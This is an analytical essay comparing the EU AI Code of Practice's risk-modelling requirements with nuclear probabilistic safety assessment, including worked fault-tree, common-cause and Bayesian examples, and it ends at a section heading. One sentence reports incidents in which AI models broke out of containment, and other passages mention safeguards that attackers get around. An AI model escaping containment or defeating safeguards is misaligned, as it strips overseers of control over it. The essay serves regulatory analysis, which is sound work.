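# Risk modelling in nuclear, aviation and medical device regulation as a benchmark for general-purpose AI

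## What the EU Code asks of risk modelling for general-purpose AI

Risk modelling sets out, in a structured way, how a technology could cause harm. Regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft and medical devices have relied on it for decades, and each field has detailed standards on how to do it. The European Union now expects it of the companies behind the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. This expectation is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a website by one of the chapter's vice-chairs, reproduces the final text. Under Measure 3.3, companies that sign the Code commit to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", but the Code does not name any.

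As a result, a provider (a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market) cannot look up whether its method qualifies, and the officials who supervise it have no stated grounds for rejecting that method. Nuclear, aviation and medical device regulators have had to decide what makes a risk model good enough to rely on, and they have done so in different ways. Some of their answers depend on long records of failures, which AI does not have, so it takes some work to find out which answers could fill the gap in Measure 3.3.

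### Legal standing

The Code is based on a statute, the EU's AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of models "with systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes with capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models and that could do damage across the Union's market or society. The Act presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (computing steps). Article 55 does not specify how a provider should model the risks.

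Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code still matters to companies that refuse to sign because, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, it informs the Commission's assessment of the alternatives they offer.

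According to the Code's objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55 attaches a "presumption of conformity" to harmonised European standards, which are separate from the Code, and lets providers rely on a code only until such a standard is published. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstated the protection when it wrote that signatories gain this presumption and that regulators will take adherence as proof of compliance.

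The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, though models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. After incidents in which models broke out of containment, the Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed in their risk assessments (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel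 holds second regular meeting*).

### From scenario to acceptance

Risk modelling is one step in the Code's process, and the measures before and after it determine how much it matters. The provider first identifies systemic risks, which must include four: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" risk scenarios, and the provider decides how many to write and in what detail.

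Measure 2.2 is a single sentence, but other parts of the Code depend heavily on it. When testing a model, evaluators must draw out its abilities at least as skilfully as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario could. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one, and so avoid some duties, only if it foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. A scenario that nobody thought of is therefore missing from the testing as well as from the risk model.

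Measure 3.3 then requires the provider to build its risk model on the scenarios and take into account findings from model evaluations, literature, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and similar sources. The glossary defines systemic risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. It adds that many people call this threat modelling, a term the drafters avoided because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

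The definition requires providers to describe pathways to harm. For a cyberattack on a power grid, a provider would have to show who might attempt it, at which steps the attacker would need the model's help, which safeguards stand in the way, and what happens when each safeguard fails. The provider would not have to attach a probability to any of these steps, so a diagram without numbers can meet the definition. The definition does not settle whether such a diagram also meets the state-of-the-art requirement.

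Likelihood first appears in Measure 3.4, on risk estimation. The provider must estimate "the probability and severity of harm", again with methods that are at least state of the art. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The measure's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix cell that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damages in euros.

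The Code's freedom over format is hard to reconcile with its strictness about method. It clearly permits a provider to report a risk as "moderate", but whether the provider's method was at the forefront depends on how it reached that rating, and the Code has no test for that. Two companies could both report "moderate" even if their estimates of the probability differed a thousandfold. GovAI describes a similar difficulty with biological risk evaluations, which are hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats all differ.

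The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it sets itself under Measure 4.1. These are normally a series of tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one above any the model has reached. The tiers must also be "defined in terms of model capabilities", while the provider "may additionally" include risk estimates. Oddly, a provider can therefore model and estimate a risk, then decide whether to accept it mainly on the results of a capability test.

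The risk model still has a role. The provider must take the results of its risk analysis into account and justify how its tiers ensure that risks stay acceptable. It probably could not write that justification without a risk model, because a test score shows only what an AI model can do, not how that capability could lead to people getting hurt.

The provider must also add a safety margin that allows for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, the track record of similar assessments, and safeguards that attackers get around. Measure 4.1 doesn't specify the size of the margin beyond "appropriate". If the provider finds the risks unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars it from proceeding until it has dealt with them. CSET observes that the provider itself chose the acceptable level, but sees some protection in requiring companies to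 set thresholds in advance, because they then cannot quietly relax them just before a release.

The last requirements concern documentation. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to give the AI Office a Model Report containing the results of its risk modelling, its estimates with a justification, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. The report therefore covers mostly results, while the justification for the method falls under Measure 10.1 of the Code. A signatory that relies on a method as best practice, as state of the art or as something newer still must record why it chose that method and provide the record if the AI Office asks.

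Martino Lena complains that providers have no duty to disclose that they have chosen what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. This is largely true of disclosure to the public. Measure 10.1 partly addresses the complaint for the AI Office, since it covers "key decisions" as well as methods. But the Office has to request this documentation, and it then needs a standard to assess it against.

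So far the Commission has not supplied one for risk modelling. Its publications have covered related subjects, as in the workshop report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the Office discussed monitoring after release and clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor does, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). In late November the scientific panel that advises the Office was still deciding the scope of its first projects, on evaluations and the main risk areas.

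The most suggestive document is *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission department that houses the AI Office. To interpret Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for risk, it examines the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose, and notes how the measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Nothing prevents reading Measure 3.3 the same way.

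### Three meanings of "state of the art"

"State of the art" has several competing definitions in technical law, and what Measure 3.3 requires depends on which one is used.

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate these risks. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A provider that does what its competitors do has therefore not yet reached the state of the art. This higher bar is justified because the chairs and vice-chairs drafted the chapter on the assumption that only some 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. If acceptance among those companies were enough, they would be setting their own standard.

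ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, gives "state of the art" almost the opposite meaning from the Code. It defines the term as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on the "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". According to a note, the state of the art reflects what people in technology and medicine generally accept as good practice, and it need not be the most advanced solution. This is close to what the Code calls best practice.

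German law distinguishes three technical standards of increasing strictness. The classic statement of them is the Kalkar decision of 1978, in which the Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the Atomic Energy Act was too vague a basis for licensing a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The least strict standard is the "generally accepted rules of technology". An authority can apply it by finding out what most practitioners think, but the law then always lags behind technical progress. The "state of technology" standard follows the front of technical development, whether or not most practitioners have accepted it yet, so officials have to enter the experts' disputes themselves. The strictest standard, which the Atomic Energy Act uses, is the "state of science and technology". It requires whatever precaution is necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge, and if engineers cannot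 yet achieve that precaution, the authority must refuse the licence.

If "state of the art" meant accepted rules, a provider would survey its competitors and match them, which the glossary rules out. Under the ISO 14971 definition, it could choose a technique with a long history over one that exists only in a recent research paper. That is sensible in fields where experience has produced established methods. General-purpose AI has few of these, so a provider would end up either borrowing methods that matured in other industries or arguing that there is no state of the art for it to fall short of.

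The Code's definition falls between the German "state of technology" and "state of science and technology". The word "research" raises the standard, since a method that researchers have published but no company has adopted could qualify, and a provider might have to use it if it is clearly better than the alternatives. The newest method may also be the least tested, however. Two recitals soften the requirement. A provider may use a less advanced method if that is enough to rule out a systemic risk conclusively, and the signatories recognise that alternative means with equal or better safety outcomes deserve consideration. Signatories must also reassess their overall safety framework at least every twelve months and keep it at least state of the art, so a method that qualified last year may not qualify now.

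Under the strictest reading, which is that of the Atomic Energy Act, a provider could not release a model if, according to the latest science, no available method could show that its risks were acceptable. Measure 3.3 does not require this, because it concerns the choice among existing methods. Measure 4.2 is closer because it bars a company from proceeding while risks are unacceptable, but the company judges this by its own criteria, whereas a reactor operator has to convince a licensing authority.

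The Code's definition does not limit "relevant" research to research on AI, and a recital allows signatories to rely on international standards as far as these cover the chapter's provisions. Engineers have used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that cause it, since the early 1960s. The nuclear industry would not consider them the "forefront" of research, but they could still go beyond best practice for an AI provider whose competitors do not use them.

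The German court upheld the open wording of the Atomic Energy Act, reasoning that a fixed rule would freeze safety at the standard in force when parliament passed it. The Code's drafters could defend Measure 3.3 in the same way. But that defence works only if a competent body keeps specifying what the open wording requires, as nuclear regulators and standards committees have done for reactors.

### Risk, probability and frequency

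The three older regimes share a basic vocabulary, much of which goes back to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Both worked on the safety of nuclear plants. To describe a risk, they argued, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer gives a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

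R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Measures 2.2 and 3.3 of the Code call for scenarios (sᵢ). Measure 3.4 calls for each scenario's likelihood (pᵢ) and the damage it does (xᵢ), which can be described in words if necessary.

Kaplan and Garrick proposed describing risk with a curve. They objected to the simpler definition in many textbooks, probability times consequence, because the product discards what matters most. Suppose one kind of accident happens once in ten years and costs €1 million, while another happens once in a million years and costs €100 billion. Both average €100,000 a year, but no regulator would treat them alike, and for systemic risks the rare catastrophe is of most concern. To draw the curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage x, adds up the likelihoods of all scenarios at least that bad. The curve shows how likely losses of x or more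 are, which keeps the two accidents distinct.

The definition also requires a list of scenarios that can never be complete, and calculation cannot fix this. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for everything the analyst has not thought of and assigning a likelihood to that too. This makes the gap explicit but does not make the likelihood any easier to estimate. For a technology as new as general-purpose AI, that category may be the largest on the list.

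They also distinguished *frequency* from *probability*, two words that people often use interchangeably. A frequency is something one could in principle count, such as a valve failing to open 3 times in 10,000 attempts, or a type of pump breaking down once in 50 years of running. A probability, in their usage, expresses how confident somebody is, given the evidence, that a statement is true. An engineer who has seen few failures does not know the frequency exactly but can still put probabilities on its possible values, such as a 90% probability that it lies between one in a hundred thousand and one in a thousand a year. The range narrows as the engineer gets more data.

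The distinction matters for Measure 3.4, which requires an estimate of "probability" without specifying which kind. No one can repeat the first year of a new AI model's release many times to count how often disaster follows. Providers can measure frequencies for some parts of a pathway, such as how often a safeguard blocks a harmful request in testing. For most other parts, they can offer only a degree of confidence, and the quality of the estimate depends on whose opinion was used, what evidence that opinion was based on, and how the analyst obtained it.

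In a *deterministic* analysis, the designer assumes that a fixed set of severe events happens and shows that the design survives them, regardless of how probable they are. A reactor designer, for example, assumes that a large cooling pipe breaks and demonstrates that the emergency systems still keep the fuel cool. This gives a clear pass or fail but can miss an accident that is not on the list. A *probabilistic* analysis covers a much wider range of events, including several things going wrong at once, and estimates how often each combination should occur. It can therefore rank accidents by importance, but it relies on numbers that may be poor. The capability tiers in Measure 4.1 somewhat resemble the deterministic approach, because certain safeguards have to be in place once a model crosses a measurable line, and nobody needs to state a probability.

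### The three regimes

Medical devices range from syringes to implanted defibrillators, and most countries require manufacturers to get some form of clearance or certification before selling the riskier ones. ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out how manufacturers should manage risk. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration enforces medical device rules. In the EU, private inspection companies called notified bodies certify devices under the supervision of national authorities.

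Aviation authorities approve the design of each type of aircraft before any airline may fly it. Manufacturers analyse the safety of the aircraft's systems with the methods in ARP4761A, which the industry bodies SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE developed together. The Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency judge the results against their own regulations.

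National regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, license the building and operation of each reactor and can order it to shut down. The International Atomic Energy Agency and engineering societies write the main standards for probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), a quantified model of how accidents could happen at a reactor.

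## How a reactor safety model is built and quantified

Nuclear engineers build PSAs in much the same way everywhere, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the method in a guide known as SSG-3. The current edition, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), is advice. National regulators decide how much of it to enforce, and engineers may use other methods that meet the same objectives. The guide still describes what a risk model has to contain in far more detail than Measure 3.3 of the Code does.

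PSA has three levels. Level 1 identifies the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimates the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year. Level 2 traces those sequences through to the release of radioactive material from the plant. A separate IAEA guide, *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2025), covers this level. Level 3 estimates the effects of the release on human health, land and food.

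Level 3 is much less developed than the other two. When IAEA (2025) proposed a guide to it, the agency's only publication on the subject dated from 1996. France commented on the proposal, in IAEA's *DS560 Draft DPP for the Safety Guide* (2025), that no IAEA standard requires a Level 3 PSA and that it is not common practice. Most reactor models therefore do not estimate harm to people. Measure 3.4 of the Code calls for the probability and severity of harm, which corresponds to Level 3, so AI providers have a more ambitious task here than most reactor operators.

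### Initiating events

The analysts first learn how the plant works from its drawings, procedures, maintenance records and operators' logs, and from the people who run it. They then list the initiating events, which are disturbances that could damage the core directly or would damage it unless the safeguards work. Some, such as a broken pipe or a relief valve that sticks open, let cooling water escape. Others mostly upset the balance between the heat the core produces and the heat the plant removes, as when a pump stops or the grid connection fails.

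If the analysts miss an initiating event, they also miss every accident that starts with it, so the IAEA recommends compiling the list of initiating events in several ways. Analysts review the deterministic analysis, search the operating records of the plant and similar ones, and compare their list with those in other PSAs. They also go through the equipment piece by piece, asking how each part could fail and what would follow, and work backwards from the loss of a safety function to its possible causes. Each method can miss events that another finds. A piece-by-piece search, for example, can identify a failure that has never happened and so does not appear in operating records.

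Two of the agency's recommendations require no failure data. If the list of initiating events omits one that appears in the PSA of a similar plant, the analysts should add it or justify leaving it out. They should also examine new design features especially closely, because these may bring new initiating events. The Code is less strict about risk scenarios, since Measure 2.2 does not require a provider to explain why its list is shorter than a competitor's.

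The list should include partial failures and very rare events with grave consequences, such as a rupture of the reactor vessel. To keep the model manageable, analysts group events that develop similarly and call for the same safeguards, then apply the strictest requirement of any event in the group to all of them. This is cautious, but the IAEA warns against groups so broad that the caution distorts the result. The agency generally prefers best estimates to worst-case assumptions, because pessimism in one part of a model can hide a weakness in another.

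### Event trees and fault trees

For each group, the analysts work out what the plant must do to avoid core damage. Typically it has to stop the chain reaction, carry heat away from the core and keep the cooling circuit intact. The analysts also define core damage, often as the point at which the metal cladding around the fuel exceeds a certain temperature. They then set a success criterion for each safeguard, such as one of two pumps running for 24 hours.

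The event tree then follows the accident forward in time and branches wherever a safeguard can succeed or fail. One example is the loss of off-site power, meaning the supply from the grid. The core gives off heat even after the reactor has shut down, and the pumps that remove this heat generally need electricity. If the grid fails, diesel generators take over. If they fail too, the plant is in a "station blackout", the loss of all alternating current. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 1998–2013*, risk analyses suggest that station blackout contributes over 70% of the overall risk at some US plants.

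The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the plant is simpler than any real one. It loses off-site power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the pumps, and each fails with probability 0.05. If both fail, there is a probability of 0.1 that power does not return in time to save the core. If all these failures are independent of one another, the event tree has three sequences:

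| Generators | Power returns in time? | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Core is safe | 0.0299 |
| Both fail | Yes | Core is safe | 0.0000675 |
| Both fail | No | Core damage | 0.0000075 |

The last row is 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about one accident in 133,000 years.

The event tree shows what happens if both generators fail, and a fault tree shows how they could fail. The fault tree's top event is the negation of the success criterion, so "at least one generator supplies power" becomes "neither generator supplies power". An AND gate sits below the top event because both generators have to fail. Each generator has an OR gate under it because any one of several causes is enough: the engine does not start, it stops while running, it is out of service for maintenance, or a technician has left its fuel valve closed. The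 analysts continue down to "basic events", which they do not break down further. Where they stop depends partly on the data. If the records cover failures of whole pumps, modelling the bearings separately adds little.

Many teams put the broad outline of an accident in small event trees and the detail in large fault trees. Others do the reverse, and the IAEA considers the choice largely a matter of preference. But it says analysts should describe the logic of the event tree in writing and justify their assumptions, because the diagram by itself provides "no reasoning, only the results of reasoning". A provider that answered Measure 3.3 with only a diagram would not meet this standard.

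### Minimal cutsets

A full model of a plant has too many branches for anyone to inspect. A computer program therefore combines the event trees and fault trees and reduces them to minimal cutsets, which are combinations of events that lead to core damage only if every event in the combination occurs. The example has only one minimal cutset: off-site power fails, generator A fails, generator B fails, and power does not return in time.

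The reduction matters most when the same part appears in several places. Suppose that both generators depend on one cooling pump. Let *a* and *b* stand for faults in the generators themselves and *p* for a fault in the pump. Generator A fails if *a* or *p* occurs, and generator B fails if *b* or *p* occurs. Both fail when:

(*a* or *p*) and (*b* or *p*) = (*a* and *b*) or *p*

Both generators now fail if *a* and *b* both occur, or if the pump alone fails (*p*). If *a* and *b* each have probability 0.04 and *p* has probability 0.01, each generator still fails with a probability of about 0.05. The probability that both fail is about 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.0116, nearly five times the 0.0025 obtained by multiplying the two generators' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

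To quantify a cutset, the program multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the other events in it. The sum over all cutsets closely approximates the core damage frequency. A real model produces an enormous number of cutsets, so the analysts discard those below a cut-off frequency. They should then show that the cut-off is low enough not to change the total significantly. The IAEA also recommends checking that a sample of the cutsets would lead to core damage and that combinations the analysts expected to see are on the list.

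Cutsets may be the most useful product of the analysis, because a cutset with a single failure reveals a weak point even if nobody knows how often that failure occurs.

### Common cause failures

In past PSAs, dependent failures have often been among the largest contributors to core damage frequency. The IAEA distinguishes four kinds of dependence. Safeguards may need the same support system, as with the cooling pump. The initiating event may destroy equipment, as when a bursting pipe strikes a valve. The same people may make mistakes that affect several systems. And similar components may fail together because they share a design flaw, a manufacturing defect or poor maintenance.

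Analysts should model shared equipment explicitly in the trees. They cannot do this for hidden flaws in similar components because they do not know what the flaws are, so they add a common cause failure to the fault tree as an extra basic event that disables several components at once. The IAEA leaves the choice of method open. The simplest method uses the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the similar components.

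Suppose the beta factor for the two diesel generators is 0.05, so that one failure in twenty has a shared cause. (That this equals each generator's failure probability is a coincidence.) The calculation then has four steps:

1. Both generators fail from a shared cause: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.
2. Each generator fails on its own with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so both do with probability 0.0475² ≈ 0.00226.
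3. Together, the probability of losing both is about 0.0025 + 0.00226 = 0.00476.
4. The core damage frequency is 0.03 × 0.00476 × 0.1 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

The result is almost twice the earlier 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, although 95% of the failures are still independent and neither generator has become less reliable. It is higher because a single shared cause can disable both generators, while independent failures rarely coincide.

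The effect is much larger with a third generator of the same type. If the three generators failed independently, they would all fail with probability 0.05³, and the core damage frequency would drop twentyfold to 3.75 × 10⁻⁷. With the beta factor it drops only to about 7.8 × 10⁻⁶, because the shared cause alone contributes 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, however many identical generators are added. The beta factor is somewhat pessimistic here because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every generator, while more elaborate methods allow for causes that disable only two of the three. Even so, installing a generator of a different design, or putting it in a different building, would reduce the risk more than adding another identical one.

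The IAEA expects analysts to justify the probabilities they assign to common cause failures by how far apart the components are, how they differ, and how the plant tests and maintains them. Analysts should use data from the plant where possible. Otherwise they can use generic figures, such as the common cause estimates that Idaho National Laboratory publishes for US reactors, if they show that the figures apply. An AI provider that puts two filters around a model faces the same problem, since one trick may get past both.

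### Human errors

Human error can disable a safeguard, just as a mechanical fault can. Human reliability analysis is the part of a PSA that identifies possible errors, estimates their probabilities and enters them in the trees as basic events. The IAEA sorts the errors by when they occur. Before an accident, a technician may leave a valve in the wrong position after a test, and nobody may notice until the valve is needed. Other errors may start the accident. During the accident, operators may misread the situation or act too late, and these errors usually contribute significantly to core damage frequency.

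Before assigning a probability to an error, the analysts read the procedures for the task, walk through the steps with operators, and look at how crews perform in the plant's simulator. The probability should reflect the time available, the stress, the training, the quality of the procedures and the working conditions. Detailed study takes a lot of effort, so analysts often start with rough values for every error and then study in detail those that turn out to matter.

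Human errors can also depend on one another. An operator who misdiagnoses an accident at the first step is more likely to get the second and third wrong. If the model treats three such errors as independent, with a probability of 0.01 each, the combination has a probability of one in a million and may fall below the cut-off before anyone sees it. The IAEA suggests temporarily raising all human error probabilities to a high value such as 0.9 and running the model again. Cutsets with several human errors then rise to the top of the list, where analysts can judge how closely the errors are connected.

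The agency also limits how much a model can rely on staff to respond to failures. Analysts should not normally assume "heroic" actions, such as entering an area with extremely high radiation, or actions for which the staff have no procedure or training. They may count on a repair only if they have strong evidence that the staff could diagnose the fault quickly and would have the parts and time to fix it.

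This is one of the weaker parts of PSA. Many methods exist, and the IAEA acknowledges that the state of the art is still evolving. Systematic modelling of harmful actions, as opposed to failures to act, is not yet general practice. There is also no agreed way to account for a plant's safety culture, though everyone accepts that it affects how often people make mistakes. Regulators have long tolerated these gaps, which suggests that a risk model can be acceptable even if some parts are immature.

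### Where the numbers come from

The IAEA recommends that analysts use the plant's own records whenever possible, and supplement them with records from similar plants if they can show that these are relevant. A new plant has no records of its own, so its analysts use those of similar plants or, failing that, generic data from nuclear plants of all types. In every case, analysts should justify their choice of data and give a full range of uncertainty as well as a single best value.

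The generic data for US reactors are in Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, which Idaho National Laboratory produced for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most of the data cover 2006 to 2020. For motor-operated valves alone, Ma and colleagues count 346 failures to open or close in 593,626 attempts. The figures for emergency diesel generators show how an analyst could arrive at a failure probability like the 0.05 in the example:

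| Way to lose the generator | Record | Estimate | Contribution over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start | 136 failures in 61,363 attempts | 0.0022 per attempt | 0.0022 |
| Fails in the first hour | 172 failures in 53,343 hours | 0.0033 per hour | 0.0033 |
| Fails later | 155 failures in 137,584 hours | 0.0012 per hour | 0.0271 |
| Out for testing or maintenance | Average of 258 generator trains | 0.0151 of the time | 0.0151 |

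The contributions add up to about 0.048. (A real model would leave maintenance out of the common cause calculation, because plants normally avoid taking both generators out of service at once.)

These data come mainly from tests, since real emergencies are rare. The 61,363 start attempts involved 234 generators, or about 17 attempts per generator per year. This regular testing is largely why the nuclear industry has good data on how its safeguards fail. AI providers can also test their safeguards many times, but unlike diesel generators, those safeguards face opponents who look for new ways to defeat them.

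Initiating events are rarer, so there is less data on them. *Loss of Offsite Power 2009 Update (2011)* reports 37 losses of off-site power at operating US reactors, or 0.028 per reactor-year, close to the 0.03 in the example. Only eight of these were weather-related, in 2,076 reactor-years of operation from 1986 to 2009. Idaho National Laboratory uses data from 2008 to 2022 to estimate how often off-site power is lost, and a longer period, 1997 to 2022, to estimate how quickly it returns.

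Old data can also mislead. US plants have generally become more reliable since the 1980s, so Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* now relies mostly on the latest fifteen years of data. Weather's share of losses of off-site power rose from 16% between 1987 and 2008 to 33% between 2009 and 2023, according to the laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024). Analysts therefore have to choose between a long record that includes outdated conditions and a shorter one that better represents current plants.

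#### Updating a failure rate

A single plant rarely has enough failures to give a reliable failure rate, and the industry average may not suit that plant. Analysts therefore combine the two kinds of data through Bayesian updating. They start with a "prior", a probability distribution for the failure rate based on general experience, and adjust it as the plant's own results come in. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the failure rate is a frequency, and the prior expresses a probability about it.

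For equipment that runs for long periods, the usual prior is a gamma distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/*b*. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution and the update is simple. After *k* failures in *T* hours, the new mean is:

(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *T*)

For diesel generators that fail after the first hour, Ma and colleagues give *a* = 3.83 and *b* = 3,250 hours, so the industry average failure rate is 0.0012 per hour. Suppose a plant's own generators have failed three times in 1,000 hours, a rate of 0.003 per hour. The updated rate is (3.83 + 3) / (3,250 + 1,000) = 0.0016 per hour, which is much closer to the industry average than to the plant's own rate. With no failures in 1,000 hours, the updated rate would be 0.0009 per hour, and it would keep falling with more failure-free hours.

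The prior is given the same weight as 3,250 hours of running, although the industry record contains 137,584 hours, because plants differ. The industry record gives a quite precise average but cannot establish how well a particular plant's generators work. Ma and colleagues add that analysts should check whether the prior and the plant's data are consistent before combining them. If a plant had thirty failures in 1,000 hours, the analyst should find out what was wrong with its generators before combining its data with the prior.

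#### Thin data in a large database

Check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, opened on all 44,791 attempts. Ma and colleagues still estimate the probability of failure to open at about 1 in 90,000, because they use a standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, that in effect adds half a failure. The estimate is very uncertain, with the top of its 90% range almost a thousand times the bottom.

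Another entry covers the safety valves on the cooling circuits of pressurised water reactors. Only four real demands on these valves were on record, and in two of them the valve failed to close again afterwards. The estimated probability of this failure is still only about 4%, because the prior carries as much weight as about 56 demands. That may well be reasonable, but a reader who saw only the 4% would not guess how little direct evidence supports it.

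Large leaks are too rare to count for each type of component, so Ma and colleagues estimate their rate by multiplying the rate of small leaks by a fixed factor, such as 0.07 for leaks from pumps and valves to the outside.

Failure records for one type of equipment can be a poor guide to another type that does much the same job. Emergency diesel generators failed to start about once in 450 attempts, whereas the generators that some plants keep specifically for station blackouts failed 14 times in 625, about ten times as often. The industry has no established method for estimating the likelihood of some basic events, such as software faults.

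### Importance and sensitivity

The core damage frequency is one of several results that the IAEA expects from a Level 1 PSA. The analysts should also calculate how much each event matters, and different measures of importance can rank the events differently. One measure, called Fussell–Vesely importance, is the share of the core damage frequency that comes from cutsets containing the event. Another, risk achievement worth, shows how much the frequency would rise if the event were certain to happen. For the example with a beta factor, they give:

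| Event | Share of core damage frequency | Increase if the event is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators fail from a shared cause | 53% | 210 times |
| Generator A fails on its own | 47% | 10.5 times |
| Power does not return in time | 100% | 10 times |

The first column shows where an improvement would reduce the risk most. If the operator could always restore power in time, this model would predict no core damage. The second column shows where losing a protection would increase the risk most. A shared failure of the generators is by far the most dangerous event, so an operator should be especially careful about anything that makes it more likely, such as having the same crew service both generators on the same day.

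In a sensitivity study, analysts change an assumption and rerun the model. In the example, lowering the beta factor from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the core damage frequency to 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, and raising the factor to 0.10 increases the frequency to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The IAEA recommends such studies for assumptions that are uncertain and likely to affect the result. They show whether a conclusion holds under a different assumption, but not how probable that assumption is. Analysts usually vary one assumption at a time, so they can miss the effect of several being wrong together unless they also test combinations.

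### Three kinds of uncertainty

The IAEA divides the uncertainty in a Level 1 PSA into three kinds. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the model's numerical inputs, such as the failure rate of a pump. Analysts give each input a probability distribution and carry these distributions through the model, usually by drawing thousands of random sets of values and recalculating the core damage frequency for each set. This produces a range of core damage frequencies.

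If two generators get their failure probability from the same data, any error in the data affects both, so the program should draw one value and use it for both generators. Drawing separate values would underestimate the risk, because shared uncertainty raises the chance of a joint failure in much the same way as a shared defect. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, which averages 0.05. With separate draws, the average probability that both generators fail is 0.05² = 0.0025. With one shared draw, it is (0.01² + 0.09²) / 2 = 0.0041, about 60% higher.

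*Modelling uncertainty* concerns the methods and assumptions, such as whether the beta factor describes well how generators fail together. Analysts can explore some of this with sensitivity studies. *Incompleteness uncertainty* arises because nobody can guarantee that the analysts have found every accident sequence. The IAEA says it is "not possible to address this type of uncertainty explicitly".

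This admission limits what can be concluded from the calculated range, which mainly covers uncertainty in the numbers. A narrow range shows only that the analysts have good data on the accidents they thought of. A Level 1 PSA does not normally include Kaplan and Garrick's extra category for unforeseen scenarios. Instead, the IAEA tries to limit the number of such scenarios through its overlapping searches for initiating events, and it advises operators to combine PSA with deterministic analysis and several layers of protection when they make decisions.

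### Malicious acts

SSG-3 covers fires, floods, earthquakes, aircraft crashes and explosions at nearby factories, but excludes hazards from malicious acts such as war, sabotage and terrorism. It does cover a military aircraft crashing into the plant by accident. The IAEA deals with security in a separate series of publications.

An attacker is hard to include in a PSA, probably because of how the methods work. Analysts treat two independent failures as an unlikely coincidence, but a saboteur can cause both on purpose. Someone who knows the minimal cutsets can pick the easiest one, and will change plans if the operator strengthens it. Records of equipment failures are little help in predicting such attacks. The list of cutsets could also serve as instructions for an attacker, so the IAEA treats a Level 1 PSA as sensitive information.

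For general-purpose AI, this exclusion may be a bigger obstacle than the shortage of failure data. Of the four risks that the Code requires every provider to consider, all but loss of control largely concern people who intend the harm. A provider can still use event trees and fault trees to describe how an attack might succeed and which safeguards might stop it. But SSG-3 offers no precedent for estimating how often people will try, or how quickly they will get around a safeguard that worked in testing.

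## How nuclear regulators decide that a modelling method is acceptable

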